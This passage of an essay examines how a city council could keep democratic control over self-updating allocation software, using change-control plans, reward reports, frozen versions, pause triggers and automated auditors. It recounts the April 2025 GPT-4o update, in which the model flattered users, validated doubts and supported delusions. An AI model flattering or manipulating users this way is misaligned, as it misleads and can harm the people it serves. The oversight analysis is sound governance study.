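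The timing is realistic, because residents would still need time to hear evidence and change their minds even if video calls replaced travel. The argument is weaker where it assumes that residents must deliberate on every version. Parliament doesn't debate each interest rate before the Bank of England sets it, because Parliament has already authorized a procedure for setting rates. A council can likewise authorize a procedure for changing the software, and the test for each change is then whether it follows that procedure.

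| What changes | Example | Did the council authorize it? |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, the estimates inside the model | The predicted gain from package Y rises from 0.30 to 0.31 points | Usually, since it told the system to learn from results |
| Levers | The system begins choosing the times of residents' appointments | Only if it listed appointment times as a lever |
| Objective | The weight on group B rises from 1 to 1.2 | No |

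Parameter changes can still add up. Suppose the predicted gain from package Y rises by 0.003 points a week, 1 per cent of its starting value. After 34 weeks it reaches 0.402, and the system switches its funding from package X to package Y. If the estimates follow good evidence, the switch is what the council asked for. But a fault in the survey could produce the same steady rise, and no single update would look large enough to investigate.

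Some parameter changes also alter the objective. Suppose the city uses falls in complaints and in missed appointments as weekly proxies for wellbeing and gives them equal weight. Package X cuts complaints by 10 per cent and missed appointments by 2 per cent, while Y cuts them by 2 and 8 per cent. X scores 6 and Y scores 5. The software then refits the weights to new survey answers, changing them to 0.4 for complaints and 0.6 for missed appointments. Y now scores higher than X, by 5.6 to 5.2.

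Refitting the proxy weights has changed what counts as wellbeing from week to week, though an engineer might call it recalibration. Scheuerman describes something similar in constitutional law, where judges under pressure to keep up with events tend to present fundamental changes as ordinary interpretation. The council would have to classify the proxy weights as part of the objective before the system starts, or approve in advance the method for refitting them.

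Counting versions therefore overstates the problem in some cases and understates it in others. A better measure is how often two versions would choose differently. An auditor could run the version the inquiry examined on data from the 26 weeks since. If its choices match those actually made in 25 of those weeks, the inquiry's findings still apply, but if they differ in 15, the council needs a new inquiry.

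### Where regulation becomes automatic

Yeung, whose account of hypernudges concerned individual choices, also describes a broader practice called *algorithmic regulation*. A system continually collects data about some activity and uses it to manage risk or change behaviour. Where necessary, it automatically refines its own operations to reach a goal specified in advance. Yeung divides the process into three stages, each with two possible settings. Applied to the city, they look like this:

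| Stage | Slower setting | Faster setting |
|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | Fixed: the proxy weights stay the same until the council votes | Adaptive: the software refits them each week |
| Monitoring | Historic data: the system responds to last month's survey | Predictions: it responds to who is likely to be dissatisfied next month |
| Correction | Recommendation: the director receives a proposed package | Automatic execution: the software funds the package |

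The settings combine into eight forms of regulation. In the form that uses all three faster settings, the software adjusts the standard, predicts who will fall short of it and acts, without anyone in the city having to decide.

Fixing the standard would give the council more control, with fewer interventions, than having the director approve each package, even if the software continued to predict and act by itself. Her approval would put a person at the correction stage, but she would be reviewing 52 proposals a year under a standard that may have changed since the previous proposal. Engin and colleagues call such oversight nominal when the reviewer lacks the capacity or authority to contest what she sees.

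### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One example of rapid change is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users. OpenAI started releasing the update on 24 April 2025. The company trains its models using several reward signals, whose relative weights shape how a model behaves. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, made changes to memory, and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they caused the flattery.

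Before the release, automated evaluations generally looked good, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged flattery, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions when it decided to release the model.

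OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. Over the weekend, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the reversal followed widespread complaints, including some that the model had supported outright delusions. In its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

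Testers partly noticed the problem before the release, and users and staff recognized it afterwards. No public body helped approve or withdraw the update, and the episode was over in about five days, sooner than a legislature could normally arrange a hearing. OpenAI had expected the change to be fairly subtle and hadn't announced it proactively. But adding a reward signal changes the objective, so an update like this would have needed a vote in the city.

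Most of the details come from OpenAI, which had reasons to present its correction as quick. The account is still useful because it includes unflattering facts, especially the company's decision to override the testers. OpenAI has since promised to let such concerns block a release even when user trials look good.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

A council could approve a range within which the software may change by itself. American law has allowed this for medical devices since December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application to the Food and Drug Administration. Under guidance the agency finalized in December 2024, the plan for an AI-enabled device describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the agency authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes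 without a new application.

Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that continue to learn. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Changes that the provider specified at the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation don't count as substantial. However, providers carry out the assessment themselves for most systems on the high-risk list, including those that evaluate eligibility for public benefits. They can therefore both define the range of permitted changes and judge whether it is acceptable, which falls well short of democratic approval.

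The American agency reviews the plan, but it judges whether a device remains safe and effective for a stated medical use. Residents disagree about what the city's system should be for, so experts could check a proposed range but couldn't authorize it on the council's behalf.

Suppose the council lets each predicted gain move by up to 10 per cent from its last reviewed value, and allows no change to the levers or objective. The limit has to apply to the total change since that review, because the 1 per cent weekly rise in Y would never exceed a limit of 10 per cent per update. A limit on the total would stop the rise in week 11, when the estimate passed 0.33.

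Waiting for approval harms residents if the new estimate is right. If Y's true gain has risen to 0.41, it would produce 8,200 WELLBYs a year compared with X's 8,000. Residents would then lose about 100 WELLBYs during a six-month wait, worth £1.3 million at the Treasury's price. A wider range would reduce that loss but would also let the software change more before anyone reviewed it.

### Reward reports and frozen versions

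Thomas Krendl Gilbert and colleagues proposed *reward reports*, which record what a learning system is optimizing and why its designers chose that. Developers keep updating a reward report while the system runs, whereas most earlier documentation described a model at one moment. Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation* describes the change-log as the core of the report. Interconnects' *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* presents the reports as a framework for continued deliberation and accountability after a system is released.

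An entry for the city's recalibration might read: "Week 14. Weight on missed appointments raised from 0.5 to 0.6 to fit new survey answers. Funding moved from X to Y. Approved by the data team only." A councillor who would never notice the change in the code could see from this entry that the team had exceeded its authority.

If each weekly entry takes a day and a half to prepare, the report will take 78 working days a year, and few councillors will read all 52 entries. The people who write the entries also have to recognize a significant change when they make one, which OpenAI did not. Somebody also has to be able to assess what the report discloses. Engin and colleagues cite the Basel II banking rules, under which international banks disclosed their internal risk models to regulators who lacked the technical capacity to judge them. The consequences became visible in the 2008 financial crisis.

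A *frozen version* is a copy of the software that the city stores unchanged. The council can freeze the running system during an inquiry so that the findings still apply to the system residents are living under. It can also store an approved version to return to if an update goes wrong. OpenAI could withdraw its update quickly partly because it still had the previous model.

Freezing the system means forgoing improvements. Suppose learning would steadily raise the system's gain from 8,000 to 8,400 WELLBYs a year over twelve months. Freezing it for the first six months would lose about 50 WELLBYs, or £650,000, if the software caught up immediately afterwards. This is a modest loss to accept for a usable inquiry. During a longer freeze, the model's estimates would become less accurate as residents moved, prices rose and services changed, and old security faults would remain unless the council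 exempted repairs.

### Pause triggers and expiry dates

A pause trigger stops updates, or restores the last approved version, when a measurement crosses a set threshold. The city might pause the system if the gap between groups A and B exceeds 2.6 points or if complaints double. Unlike a resident's challenge to the objective, a trigger doesn't depend on anyone collecting signatures.

Random variation will set off some triggers. If the city checks 20 measurements a week, and each has a 1 per cent chance of crossing its threshold by accident, it should expect about ten false alarms a year (20 × 52 × 0.01). Officials would soon ignore them. Requiring the same measurement to cross its threshold two weeks running would reduce this to about one false alarm in ten years, if the weekly errors are independent, but would let a real fault continue for an extra week.

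Numerical triggers can also miss a fault completely. OpenAI's evaluations and user trial looked good, so a rule based on those figures would not have stopped the release. The city should therefore also let certain people, such as senior caseworkers, pause updates for a few days on their own judgement, even though some of those pauses will be unnecessary.

An expiry date ends the system's authority unless the council votes to renew it, so the software no longer keeps running just because the council does nothing. But renewal can become routine. The US Congress set several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005. It made most of them permanent in 2006 and repeatedly extended the rest until they lapsed in 2020.

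The council may also have no realistic alternative by the time it votes on renewal. Engin and colleagues argue that a government damages later legitimacy when it builds systems that future publics can't reverse. If the city has dismissed everyone who knew how to allocate services without the optimizer, councillors can only renew it or disrupt services. Keeping a small team that allocates services in one district without the optimizer would preserve a choice, though the city would have to pay for two systems.

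### When slow correction does harm

All these devices slow the system down, and delay also harms people. Social Europe's *The challenge of instant democracy* suggests that a slow response to a pandemic or to climate change would amount to a crime. In *SLOMODEMO*, van Kersbergen describes a dilemma in which governments either speed up decisions by bypassing democratic procedures or keep the procedures and fail to solve problems. He expects either choice to make people more disenchanted with democracy.

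For example, during a heatwave the city's data might show within two days that older people who receive home visits are far less likely to be hospitalized. A vote that takes eight weeks would come too late. The council could authorize extra visits in advance for any heatwave, limit them to two weeks and require a public account afterwards. But Scheuerman warns that executives who want more power can gain much by exaggerating or even manufacturing crises. The power should therefore begin when the national weather service issues a warning, so that the director doesn't declare the emergency herself.

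For ordinary faults, the council could make it easier to undo a change than to introduce one. Officials could restore the last approved version the same day, since the council has already deliberated on it, while a new lever would wait for a vote. That reason wouldn't justify an immediate shutdown, which might leave residents without the system's services. If the older version has the same fault, officials would need authority to run a simpler schedule, such as alternating the packages, until the council met.

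### Can automated auditors keep up?

Software could check every version before it runs, but if no person made the final judgement, Engin and colleagues' objection to having one AI system oversee another would apply. They also accept that people can't monitor systems at this scale unaided, and they favour *hybrid institutions*, in which machines find the cases that need attention and people with real authority judge them.

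This extends the council's oversight only if auditors can follow up on the warnings. Suppose the auditing software flags 10 of the year's 52 versions, and a human auditor needs two weeks to examine each. One person can do those 20 weeks of work. If the city switched to daily updates and the software flagged the same proportion, auditors would have about 70 versions to examine, which would take 140 weeks of work. Rosa's point about faster message-writing applies here, because quicker checking won't keep up if the number of versions grows faster still. The council should allow only as many updates as its auditors can keep up with.

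The auditing software will also miss things, especially if it uses the same data as the optimizer. If both measure success by satisfaction, the software could approve package Z, which raises satisfaction only by lowering people's expectations. People should examine some of the versions the software passes. If 4 of the 42 unflagged versions were faulty, a random sample of five would have only about a 41 per cent chance of including at least one, and examining the sample would take another ten weeks.

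Someone must also be able to act on the results of the automated checks. The checks let the human auditor oversee far more versions than she could read herself, provided she can suspend an update and must explain her decisions to the council. If the warnings go only to the contractor, or to a third program that screens them for importance, the council gains no control and the city has more software to maintain.
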